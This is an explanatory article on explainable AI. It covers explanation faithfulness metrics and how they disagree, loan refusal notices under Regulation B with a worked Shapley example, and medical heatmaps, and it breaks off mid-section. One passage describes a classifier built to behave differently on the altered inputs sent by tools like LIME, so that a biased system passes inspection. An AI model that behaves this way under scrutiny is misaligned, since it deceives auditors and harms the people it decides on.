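# Explainability metrics and explanations in reports on AI models: what each tells the reader

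## What an explanation reports and what a metric reports

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to show people why an AI model gives the outputs it gives. Demand for it comes partly from credit and data-protection law, and partly from medicine, lending and criminal sentencing, where people use models whose workings nobody can follow by inspection. Researchers in the field produce both explanations and scores for explanations, and reports on AI models include both, often on the same page.

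Suppose a lender's report on its loan-screening model includes two lines about one applicant: "the loan was refused mainly because of missed payments" and "explanation faithfulness: 0.87". The line about missed payments gives the applicant a reason for the model's decision. The 0.87 doesn't help her understand the decision, but it is useful to someone like an auditor, who wants to know how closely the lender's explanations match what the model does. Neither line is evidence that the refusal was correct.

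### Explanations

From here on, an explanation means a statement, in words, scores or a picture, of why a model gave an output or how it behaves. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a similar definition, which covers any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. That definition sets no standard of quality. A wrong or unintelligible reason still counts as an explanation, so the quality of an explanation has to be measured separately.

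Some researchers define "explanation" differently. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a talk in which Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defines an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, whether or not the model reached it that way. Such an argument may well help an operator, the person who uses or supervises a model and must decide whether to act on its output. But it is better described as a justification, and it doesn't answer the applicant's question. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the trouble in the field to this loose use of the word. Its example is a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car's software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that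 the car was saving a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. An explanation written for one of them may be useless to the others.

The two forms of explanation that matter most for reports are feature attributions and natural-language explanations. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. For the refused loan, the scores might be 0.45 for missed payments, 0.20 for existing debt and 0.05 for a short employment record. A natural-language explanation is written in ordinary sentences, by a person or by a model. The lender's line about missed payments is one, although the lender may have got it by looking up a stock phrase for the highest score in a feature attribution. Attributions are often confused with metrics because they are made of numbers. The 0.45 for missed payments is part of the explanation, whereas the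 0.87 is an explainability metric, a number computed by a stated procedure that scores an explanation, an explanation method or the people who use it.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as one applicant's refusal, while a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. An operator can read both directly from a simple enough model. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 100 points, subtracts 15 for each missed payment in the past two years and refuses anyone who ends below 60. That rule is the global explanation. For an applicant refused after three missed payments, the local explanation is the calculation, 100 minus 45, which gives 55. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable and give decision trees and regression models as the usual examples.

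For a model too complicated to read, developers add a post-hoc explanation, one produced afterwards and usually with separate software. LIME, a widely used tool, sends the model many slightly altered copies of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model then stands in for the complicated one near that input. It can misrepresent the complicated model, and someone could cause this on purpose to get a biased system through inspection. Phillips and colleagues describe a classifier, built by Slack and colleagues, that makes its ordinary decisions on real inputs and different ones on the altered copies a tool like LIME would send.

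Researchers disagree about whether lenders and hospitals should therefore use only readable models. Some hold that readable models are less accurate, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose work the institute's report cites, replies that in many cases they are not. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution both sides that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be checked. For example, researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weigh one word against another, as a built-in explanation until several later papers cast doubt on how well the weights reflect the model's reasoning.

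### Five things a metric can measure

At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 properties proposed across 160 publications for evaluating explainable systems. Many of the properties had overlapping names. A reader of reports only needs to ask what a metric measures, and there are five common answers.

The simplest metrics measure the explanation's form, such as its length or how many features it names. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate-speech detection, includes a sparsity score, which is the share of the input that the explanation leaves out. If the lender's model uses 20 facts about an applicant and the notice names four, its sparsity is 0.8. Computing this score doesn't require running the model or asking a reader. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) treats low complexity as a common proxy for ease of understanding. It is only a proxy, because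 a four-item notice may name the wrong four items.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. A simple test for the refused loan is to take the missed payments out of the application, run the model again and see whether the case for refusal weakens. Many formulas are based on that idea, and they disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three established metrics, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. A low score is better on infidelity and sufficiency, while a high score is better on comprehensiveness. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) uses "sufficiency" for a different quantity, the extent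 to which two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction, and there a high score is better. If a lender reports only "explanation faithfulness: 0.87", a reader cannot tell which test was used, whether 0.87 is good, or whether it is the score for this applicant's explanation or an average over thousands.

Stability is the degree to which similar inputs get similar explanations. The lender could raise the applicant's stated income by a few pounds, check that the decision has not changed, and compare the two lists of reasons. If the first list gives "missed payments" and the second gives "length of employment" instead, the applicant has good reason to doubt both. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends that evaluators check stability first. It is a weak test on its own because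 a method that printed "missed payments" for every applicant would be perfectly stable.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. One way to measure it is to compare the explanation with the reasons a human expert would give. *Disagreeing Rationales* divides the number of reasons that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If the notice names missed payments, debt and income, and an experienced loan officer names missed payments, debt and length of employment, they share two reasons out of four, so the score is 0.5. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large AI models, points out that this method doesn't work for explanations in free prose, because there is no single correct text to compare them with.

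The remaining metrics measure how explanations affect people, mainly whether they understand the model better and whether they rely on it differently. An experimenter can show operators some explained decisions, then give them new applications and ask them to predict what the model will decide. The share they predict correctly is a measure of understanding. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring this separately from how well people believe they understand the model, since someone who is confident but predicts badly is likely to overuse the system.

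Scores for form, faithfulness and stability are usually computed without readers, which makes them easy to produce but limits what they show. According to *XALIGN* (2026), a paper on visual tools for studying explanations, faithfulness and stability are necessary but do not guarantee an explanation that people can use. Lago and colleagues take a similar position on medical devices. They propose a report card with a descriptive part, which identifies the explanation method, its intended users and its known failures, and a quantitative part, which gives the scores. Usefulness, the last of their four criteria, requires a study with medical professionals. They set no pass mark for any of the criteria because, in their view, each application needs its own.

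### Accuracy and confidence

Reports on models nearly always give accuracy, the share of the model's outputs that are correct. Many also give each output a confidence score, an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. These metrics evaluate the model and its individual outputs, but not explanations.

The study by Allana and colleagues reports both accuracy and faithfulness, and shows why the two are separate measures. The researchers trained models on four data sets, including the payment records of 30,000 credit customers in Taiwan, and tested ways to stop attackers from using explanations to infer personal details such as age and sex. They listed model accuracy under "utility" and faithfulness scores under "explainability". In one set-up, they added random noise to the explanations and left the model unchanged. Accuracy could not change because every prediction stayed the same, but the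 explanations and any score for their faithfulness could get worse.

The credit model was right on 75.07 percent of test cases. About 78 percent of customers in the whole data set did not default, so predicting "no default" for everybody would have been slightly more accurate. An excellent faithfulness score for explanations of the model would not have made its predictions more useful to a lender.

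Confidence is harder to separate from explanation, and some good sources don't separate them. Lago and colleagues list confidence ratings, along with heatmaps, as forms of explanation. Phillips and colleagues include among their principles of explainable AI that a system should give an answer only when its confidence is high enough. For example, a bird classifier would not name the species in a blurred photograph. An operator may find a confidence rating more useful than any list of reasons, but a rating such as "92 percent likely to default" doesn't tell an applicant why the system made that prediction.

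### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation can be faithful but implausible, or plausible but unfaithful. Gilpin and colleagues describe a model that detects cancer in medical images, where a heatmap of the influential regions highlights the hospital's name printed on the scan. If the model does rely on the name, the heatmap is faithful, and it is very useful to a developer because it reveals a fault in the model. But a plausibility metric that compared the heatmap with a radiologist's outline of the tumour would give it close to the lowest possible score, and a team that chose its explanation method by that metric would reject the one that had revealed the fault.

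In the opposite case, which is easier to miss, a plausible explanation misdescribes a good decision. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant for a sound reason, a steep rise in card balances over six months, and the lender has trained a second system on old case notes to write the notices. Loan officers mostly wrote "missed payments", so the second system writes that too, and the notice is fluent and familiar but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg use text generators trained on human-written explanations as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a judge reads one beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. In their view, asking people to rate explanations does not solve the problem, because a person who could tell whether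 an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

They also argue that better decisions do not prove an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. The argument is sound, and a high faithfulness score likewise does not show that anyone decides better. An operator may reasonably prefer an unfaithful explanation that improves decisions, but a regulator checking whether a refusal was legal needs a faithful one.

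*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats pursuing plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, since an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct. A plausible explanation can therefore lead people to trust an incorrect output.

### Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a model. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or infer it from behaviour, and the two methods can give different results. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance, the observable act of adopting a system's recommendation, because reliance can indicate trust but doesn't prove it. For example, a loan officer with 200 files to clear by Friday may accept outputs she doubts. A model is trustworthy if it deserves to be depended on for the task at hand. Gilpin and colleagues warn that explanations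 can raise trust without making the model more trustworthy. They cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people will accept an empty reason if it is phrased like an explanation.

A lender or a hospital should want appropriate reliance from its operators, which means they accept the model's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
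|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: a correct output goes to waste |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error goes through | Appropriate reliance |

Acceptance rates alone are a poor guide to where people fall in this table. If a model is right on 80 of 100 applications, two operators could each accept 80 of its outputs with very different results. One rejects exactly the 20 wrong outputs, so all 100 of her choices are appropriate. The other rejects 20 at random, which on average means 16 correct outputs and 4 wrong ones. He makes 68 appropriate choices, fewer than the 80 he would have made by accepting everything. A report that gave only their acceptance rates, or their answers to a trust questionnaire, might show no difference between them.

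When there are more than two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong output still has to find the right one, as a doctor does after rejecting a model's wrong diagnosis. Error recovery is the share of the model's wrong outputs that a person both rejects and replaces with the right answer.

The operator reviewing the refused loan can't use an average faithfulness of 0.87 to identify mistaken refusals, because the average is the same for every file. The stated reason is sometimes more useful. If the reason is "mainly because of missed payments" and she knows that the applicant's bank wrongly recorded two payments as missed and has since corrected the record, she can identify the error behind the refusal, provided the explanation is faithful.

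## The reasons given for a refused loan

In the United States, a lender that refuses a credit application has to give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she has a right to ask for them. Congress created this duty in 1976 by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The duty also covers certain unfavourable changes to existing credit. Lenders call the resulting letter an adverse action notice. When a model made the decision, the notice may be the only explanation of the model that the applicant sees.

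### What the law asks for

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice to be specific and to give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. A lender may not merely say that it followed its internal standards or that the applicant missed the qualifying score, according to the regulation's text as quoted by a poster in *reg b adverse action*, a thread on the website BankersOnline. A lender that uses a model therefore cannot give the model's output as the explanation.

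The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for the rule, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. If the lender used a scoring system, the notice may name only factors in that system and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The rule puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, because the lender must give the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if it will puzzle her.

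The interpretation otherwise requires fairly little. It sets no number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason and leave her to infer that it thought hers too short.

The reasons must also come from the stage or stages that led to the refusal. Some lenders score an application first and then pass it to a loan officer. If the applicant failed at the scoring stage, the reasons must be factors in the score. If she passed and the officer refused her, they must be factors the officer reviewed. If her score fell into a grey band and the officer then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered a credit score they used, but the CFPB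 warns that this list does not satisfy Regulation B. The credit score may be only one input to the lender's decision, so a faithful explanation of the score can fail to explain the refusal.

The interpretation gives two acceptable methods for choosing the principal reasons and allows any other that produces substantially similar results. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and name the factors on which she fell furthest short. The two methods can give different main reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history and 15 for her use of existing credit. Applicants who only just passed average 35 and 25, so she is 15 and 10 points short, and payment history is the main reason. All applicants average 38 and 35, so by that comparison she is 18 and 20 points short,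 and her use of credit is the main reason.

The regulator, the CFPB, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much other guidance. In April 2026 it issued a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, whatever the lender intended. Shanklin and colleagues note that these changes left in place the duty to send notices, the official interpretation, and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A lender that uses a complex model must still give applicants accurate reasons.

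Congress had two purposes for the notices. The Senate report of 1976 argued that creditors who have to explain their decisions will be less likely to discriminate. This works only if the explanation is faithful. Otherwise, a lender could refuse an applicant because of her sex and give a harmless reason. The second purpose was to educate applicants, because someone who knows why she was refused can improve her record or correct an error in it.

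### How one bank's researchers choose the reasons

A scorecard that adds up points gives each factor its own score, so the regulator's two methods are easy to apply. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) deal with models that don't give each factor a separate score, which makes the methods harder to apply. They worked at Wells Fargo, a US bank that later filed a patent application for their procedure. They point out that even a linear model becomes hard to explain once it includes interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the value of another.

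The researchers start with a model that predicts the probability that an applicant will default. The bank refuses anyone whose probability is above a threshold. For the explanation, the researchers convert the probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes about 2.2. Higher log-odds are worse for the applicant.

They then group related inputs into factors that would make sense in a letter. Several measures of past borrowing, for example, might become "credit history". Next they choose a reference input, here the profile of an approved applicant, and calculate how much worse the refused applicant's score is than the reference's. Finally, they use Shapley values to divide that gap among the factors.

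Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide what a team has earned jointly among its members. To apply them to a loan, start with the reference profile and switch its factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values until the whole profile is hers. Each switch changes the score by some amount. The amount can depend on which factors have switched already, so the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average:

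contribution of a factor = average over all orders of (score just after its switch − score just before)

The contributions always add up to the gap between the two applicants. The bank names the factors with the largest contributions, up to the number of reasons it wants to give. Nair and colleagues call this version Baseline Shapley and recommend it partly because it needs only runs of the model on mixed profiles. Four factors give 16 such profiles and ten give 1,024, which a computer can handle easily.

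Contributions can add up exactly even if the bank chose a poor reference or poor groups. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes this point about its own Shapley method, which averages the contributions over several reference applicants. Nair and colleagues discuss several references, including the point on the approval boundary nearest to the refused applicant, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the boundary, because the notice has to explain why the bank refused this person when it approved others, and an applicant who only just passed shows what the refused applicant would have needed. One of the regulator's two methods uses the same comparison. Shanklin and colleagues' argument seems right, and it means that a bank could follow the Wells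 Fargo procedure correctly and still compare applicants with a standard they didn't have to meet to be approved.

Grouping causes a different difficulty. If the largest contribution belongs to a group covering revolving credit, such as credit cards, the bank still doesn't know whether to write "high utilization", "high balance" or "low limit", each of which would send the applicant to check something different. The bank also can't find a group's contribution by calculating one for each input and adding them up. If a penalty of 6 applies only when three inputs are all bad, and two of them belong to the same group, calculating each input separately gives each one 2, so the pair gets 4. If the bank treats the pair as one factor, the pair gets 3 and the remaining input gets 3. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* warns against adding up single-input contributions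 because widely used software, such as TreeSHAP, produces its contributions input by input.

### A refusal with four factors

Shanklin and colleagues use a small example to show what the procedure does when two factors interact. The applicant has a short credit history, high utilization (she uses a large share of her available credit), a delinquency (an overdue debt) and many inquiries (recent requests by lenders to see her file). The delinquency adds 3 to her log-odds of default and the inquiries add 2.5. Short history and high utilization add 4, but only when they occur together. Her log-odds are therefore 9.5 higher than the reference applicant's.

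The delinquency and the inquiries always add the same amounts, so their contributions are 3 and 2.5. The four factors can switch in 24 orders. In the 12 orders where utilization switches before history, the switch to a short history adds 4, and in the other 12 it adds nothing. History's average contribution is therefore 2, and utilization's is also 2 by the same reasoning. The four contributions add up to 9.5, the total effect of switching all four factors. A notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries.

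The notice is accurate in that the delinquency and the inquiries both raised her score. But reducing her utilization alone to the reference level would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either the delinquency or the inquiries alone. Suppose her score is 3.5 above the refusal threshold. Reducing her utilization would get her the loan, but clearing the delinquency would leave her score slightly above the threshold. If the utilization figure in her file is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

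Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking factors by what each correction would achieve on its own also fails. If the model imposes a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would therefore give neither factor any weight, and the bank's notice might mention neither. Shapley values would at least divide the penalty equally between them.

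The bank's grouping also affects which reasons appear. If the bank had combined history and utilization into one factor, "use of credit", that factor would have had a contribution of 4 and come first on the notice, even though the model, the applicant and the gap of 9.5 would be the same.

### Scoring the notice

The procedure produces an explanation, but measuring how faithful that explanation is requires a metric. Shanklin and colleagues proved that three such metrics, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, can contradict one another, and the metrics' definitions show how. In these definitions, s(x) is the model's score for applicant x, and R is the set of factors listed in a notice.

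Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the named factors are taken away:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A large fall is a good result, because it means that the model's decision depended on those factors. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the named factors remain:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Here a small fall is good, because it means the named factors nearly account for the decision by themselves. Researchers first defined both metrics for models that classify text, where "taking away" means deleting words. For a loan, it means resetting a factor to the reference applicant's value.

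The paper does not score any notices for the applicant with four factors, but the figures below follow from its example by simple arithmetic. The table includes the notice that the Shapley procedure would produce, one that names utilization in place of the inquiries, and one that names the two factors that would help most if each were corrected alone.

| Factors named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Average Shapley contribution |
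|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Delinquency and utilization | 7 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| History and utilization | 4 | 5.5 | 2 |

Resetting the delinquency and the inquiries, the two reasons in the Shapley notice, lowers the score by 5.5 (3 + 2.5). Resetting the delinquency and utilization lowers it by 7 (3 + 4), because a short history does no harm without high utilization, so the whole joint effect of 4 disappears. The notice with utilization is therefore better on comprehensiveness. The Shapley notice is better on sufficiency, because the score falls by only 4 if the delinquency and the inquiries are all that remains of her bad record. If only the delinquency and utilization remain, it falls by 6.5, since removing the inquiries takes away 2.5 and removing the short history takes away the joint effect.

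The notice naming history and utilization has the worst comprehensiveness of any pair. Each correction is worth 4 by itself, but making both is still worth only 4 because they remove the same 4. A bank that as a rule named the most valuable single corrections would send this notice, and the notice would fail a comprehensiveness test.

These results don't depend on using log-odds. Each score compares the original application with a single altered one, so converting to probabilities would change the sizes of the scores but not their order.

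Infidelity works differently, because it scores a full list of contributions and not just the choice of factors to name. The evaluator changes the input, uses the list to predict how much the score should fall, and compares the prediction with what happens:

infidelity = average over changes I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

In this formula, φ is the list of contributions, I is a change to the input, and φ·I is the fall the list predicts. When each change resets whole factors to the reference, the predicted fall is the sum of those factors' contributions. An infidelity of zero means every prediction was exact.

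The evaluator chooses which changes to try, and this choice can reverse the result. The Shapley list gives 2 for history, 2 for utilization, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries, while a rival list of the single corrections gives 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. If the evaluator resets one factor at a time, the rival list predicts every fall exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley list has 2. If the evaluator resets three factors at a time, the rival list counts the joint effect twice in half of the cases and has an infidelity of 8, while the Shapley list again has 2. A lender could truthfully report an infidelity of 2 in both cases, and a reader could not tell from this number whether the lender had used the better list.

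The Shapley procedure also implies a metric. Shanklin and colleagues prove that choosing the largest contributions is the same as choosing the notice that ranks highest on a certain correlation test. The test resets many different groups of factors, weights each group according to its size, and measures whether the model's score falls further when a group includes more of the factors named in the notice. In the example, the results are about 0.69 for the delinquency and inquiries, 0.60 for the delinquency and utilization, and 0.43 for history and utilization. The Wells Fargo notice always ranks highest on this test, so a bank could not use the result as independent evidence of faithfulness.

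### How far metrics agree in practice

An invented applicant can show that metrics sometimes disagree, but not how often. Two measurements from 2026 give some idea.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on four models that read documents such as forms, receipts and business letters. It ranked the methods by each of 17 metrics and measured how closely the rankings matched, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. Five faithfulness metrics agreed strongly. They included a version of sufficiency and the area over the perturbation curve, which is similar to comprehensiveness but removes more and more of the important features and averages the falls in the score. A sixth, Sensitivity-N, agreed moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and a metric called monotonicity agreed with none of them.

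Saifullah and colleagues found strong agreement between metrics related to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. This is consistent with the loan example because the study ranked methods by their average results over whole data sets. A method that picks out irrelevant words will do badly on both metrics, and a good one will do fairly well on both, even if the metrics disagree about many single documents. The finding is much more useful to a bank choosing software than to an applicant, whose notice depends on what the software does in her case.

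Loan applications are more like the tables of data studied in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026). The study used 32 data sets and three explanation methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs) and feature ablation (which resets one feature at a time and records the change in output). It scored each method with two faithfulness metrics. Faithfulness Estimate runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the contributions an explanation assigns to features match the changes in the model's output. Selectivity measures how the output responds as the evaluator removes features in order of importance, and lower scores are better.

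The two metrics scored the same explanations very differently. Among models of middling quality, on cases that every model got right, the average Faithfulness Estimate was about 0.20 for LIME, 0.45 for Kernel SHAP and 0.90 for feature ablation. Average Selectivity was 0.495, 0.500 and 0.488 respectively. A reader given only the Faithfulness Estimate would conclude that feature ablation is far better, but would conclude that the choice of method hardly matters if given only Selectivity.

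Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation has an unfair advantage on Faithfulness Estimate, since the method and the metric both alter features and measure the effect on the output. The rival list in the loan example had the same advantage. It consisted of single corrections, so it was certain to score perfectly when the evaluator made single corrections. In *DocXEval*, too, two of the methods with the best faithfulness rankings cover or reset parts of the input. Others near the top do not, so the resemblance can't account for the whole ranking. Still, a very high score deserves less credit when the method and the metric do nearly the same calculation.

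### Different questions or faulty instruments

The metrics may disagree because they are all meant to measure the same thing and some do it badly, in which case researchers should find and discard the bad ones. But if they measure different things, discarding some won't help, and whoever uses a metric has to decide which of those things matters.

Shanklin and colleagues take the second view. They rewrite eight faithfulness metrics in a common form, which sets out what altered inputs a metric uses, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how the metric combines the results. Every metric tests an explanation by how the model scores the original and altered inputs. The metrics share an idea of accuracy but apply it to different statements about the model. A notice that lists "delinquency and inquiries" can have several meanings, and its wording does not show which one the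 bank intended. It can mean that the score would have been much lower without these factors, which comprehensiveness tests. It can also mean that these factors alone would have produced a score nearly as bad, which sufficiency tests. If the notice gives each factor's contribution, it can mean that these numbers predict how the score would change, which infidelity tests.

The evidence that some metrics are faulty comes mainly from *DocXEval*. Monotonicity scores an explanation either 0 or 1, and Saifullah and colleagues found that it gave 0 most of the time, because a tiny irregularity in the model's response is enough to fail the test. Infidelity gave almost identical scores to every method except the two that rely on attention weights. A metric that can't tell 13 methods apart isn't measuring some other interesting difference between them. Saifullah and colleagues judged both metrics unreliable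 for their purpose.

Nearly every metric that alters the input has a less obvious fault. Resetting features can create cases unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year credit history. The model may respond erratically to such an impossible applicant, which makes the metric's score misleading about the real one. Saifullah and colleagues tried to limit the problem by choosing replacement values that disturbed their models least.

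In the refused loan example, however, comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the two leading notices in opposite orders even though every score is exact and the model's response to each combination of factors is known. Sampling error and erratic behaviour therefore cannot explain the disagreement, and Shanklin and colleagues are right that better measurement would not remove it. Their formal proof uses a model whose score never falls when a feature is added, which shows that the reversals do not require a strange model.

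Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) challenge this conclusion most directly in *DeepFaith*. They prove that a single explanation can be the best possible on ten faithfulness metrics at once, provided that a suitable list of contributions exists. In a suitable list, removing a set of features with a larger total contribution always causes at least as large a change as removing a set with a smaller total. If such a list always existed, the metrics would have a correct answer to converge on, and their disagreements would matter much less.

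No such list exists for the refused loan. Removing history lowers the score by 4 and removing the delinquency lowers it by 3, so history must contribute more than the delinquency. Removing utilization lowers the score by 4 and removing the inquiries lowers it by 2.5, so utilization must contribute more than the inquiries. History and utilization together must then outweigh the delinquency and the inquiries together. But removing history and utilization together lowers the score by 4, while removing the other two lowers it by 5.5, which requires the opposite. The theorem of Guo and colleagues applies to models that meet its condition, and a simple interaction between two factors was enough to violate that condition.

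They also built software that learns to produce explanations with high scores, and it had the best overall faithfulness across the ten metrics in 12 tests on images, text and tables. This is a practical gain, but the training rewarded the property that the metrics share. They restated infidelity as a correlation, which removes one source of disagreement by changing the metric. A list of contributions that are all ten times too large would do badly on the original formula but well on a correlation.

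When two metrics disagree, one may be faulty, or they may measure different things. If the disagreement would remain even with exact measurement, they measure different things. Infidelity can be an example of either case, depending on how the inputs are changed. It could not distinguish good methods from bad when random noise was added to documents. But it clearly separated the two lists of reasons for the refused loan when whole factors were reset to a reference, and the order of the lists reversed when the evaluator changed the number of factors.

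For refusal notices, the law narrows the choice of question but does not settle it. The regulator's example and the educational purpose both support a reference near the approval boundary. Joint effects are harder to settle. Regulation B does not require a lender to say how much each factor counted, so it gives no particular support to treating Shapley contributions as the "principal reasons". The educational purpose favours pointing the applicant to utilization, but the either-or penalty shows that naming a single correction does not work as a general rule. Shanklin and colleagues leave the matter open. A bank that uses the Wells Fargo procedure ought at least to explain why a fair division of the gap among the factors should determine which factors the applicant is told about.

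### What the applicant and the auditor can learn

The applicant learns from the notice which parts of her record to check. She can ask for her credit file, find the overdue debt, and dispute it if it belongs to somebody else. She can also wait for the inquiries to age before she applies again. A comprehensiveness score of 5.5 or an infidelity score of 2 would give her nothing to check, even if the bank calculated it perfectly.

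The applicant cannot tell from the notice whether it is accurate. A notice that named two factors the model had ignored would look the same, and she cannot access the model to check. An auditor with access can reset the named factors for thousands of refused applicants and see whether their scores change. To do this, the auditor needs to know the metric, the reference, how the inputs were grouped and how many factors were reset at a time, because each of these changed the result for one applicant with four factors.

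An average faithfulness score cannot identify mistaken refusals, and scores for single cases are little better at it. Pereira and colleagues compared cases that all their models got right with cases that all of them got wrong. In the middling group of models, the average Faithfulness Estimate for Kernel SHAP was 0.45 when the models were right and 0.46 when they were wrong. LIME's average fell from 0.20 to 0.14, but its scores varied so widely that this difference is much too small for a loan officer to use as a warning.

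The scores can show the auditor that a notice has left something out. In the example, the notice has a comprehensiveness of 5.5, and replacing the inquiries with utilization would have raised it to 7. That difference would lead the auditor to the joint effect of history and utilization, the largest single item in the refusal, which the applicant's letter does not mention.

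## Heatmaps on medical images

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a feature attribution in which the features are pixels or patches of an image. A colour scale shows how much influence each one has on the model's output. Developers of medical imaging models usually draw the explanation on the scan itself because a chest X-ray may reach the model as a million pixels, and a doctor could do nothing with a list of the ones that mattered.

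### Two ways to make a heatmap

Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.90 for tuberculosis. The plainest gradient method measures how fast that score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. The software runs the X-ray through the model and records the score. It then works backwards through the network, with the same calculus that developers use in training, to find the rate of change for each pixel:

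heat at pixel i = |∂s / ∂xᵢ|

Here s is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. Pixels with a rate near zero appear cold, and those with the highest rates appear hottest. One backward pass computes the rate for every pixel, so the map takes almost no time to produce.

*Improved Semantic Segmentation of Tuberculosis—Consistent Findings in Chest X-rays* includes a map of this kind for a patient with a patchy shadow in the upper right lung. The map was hot over the shadow, matching the experts' combined markings, but it was also hot in a few spots in the upper left lung, where they had marked nothing. The researchers counted these spots as false positives but thought they might still be useful, since a radiologist would have to check them. This treats the heatmap as a second detector of disease, but as an explanation of the model's score, it is wrong about those spots only if the score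 did not depend on them.

Many studies with clinicians use a coarser gradient method called Grad-CAM. It works near the end of the network, where the model has reduced the scan to a small grid of detected patterns. The software weights each pattern by its effect on the score, adds the patterns together and stretches the result to the size of the scan. The resulting heatmap shows a smooth blob instead of scattered dots.

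Occlusion, the other main approach, covers parts of the image. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* applied it to a model that scores lung scans for cancer. The software masks one region, runs the model again, records the change in the malignancy score, moves the mask by a fixed step and repeats until it has covered the whole image:

heat at a patch = s(x) − s(x with the patch covered)

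If masking a nodule lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.50, that patch gets 0.40. If masking the shoulder lowers it from 0.90 to 0.89, the shoulder gets 0.01. The arithmetic is easier to follow than a gradient, but a grid of 16 by 16 patches needs 256 extra runs of the model for each image. The researchers found this manageable because they had only 20 images.

The two methods can give different maps of the same model. Suppose the score rises with the brightness of a shadow up to a ceiling, and this shadow is already much brighter than it needs to be to reach that ceiling. A slight change in brightness doesn't affect the score, so the gradient map shows the shadow as cold. Covering the shadow makes the score drop sharply, so the occlusion map shows it as hot. Each map accurately shows the effect of a different change to the image. Occlusion fails when a patient has two shadows and either would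 be enough for a full score, because covering one at a time doesn't change the score, just as correcting one factor didn't help under the either-or penalty in the loan example.

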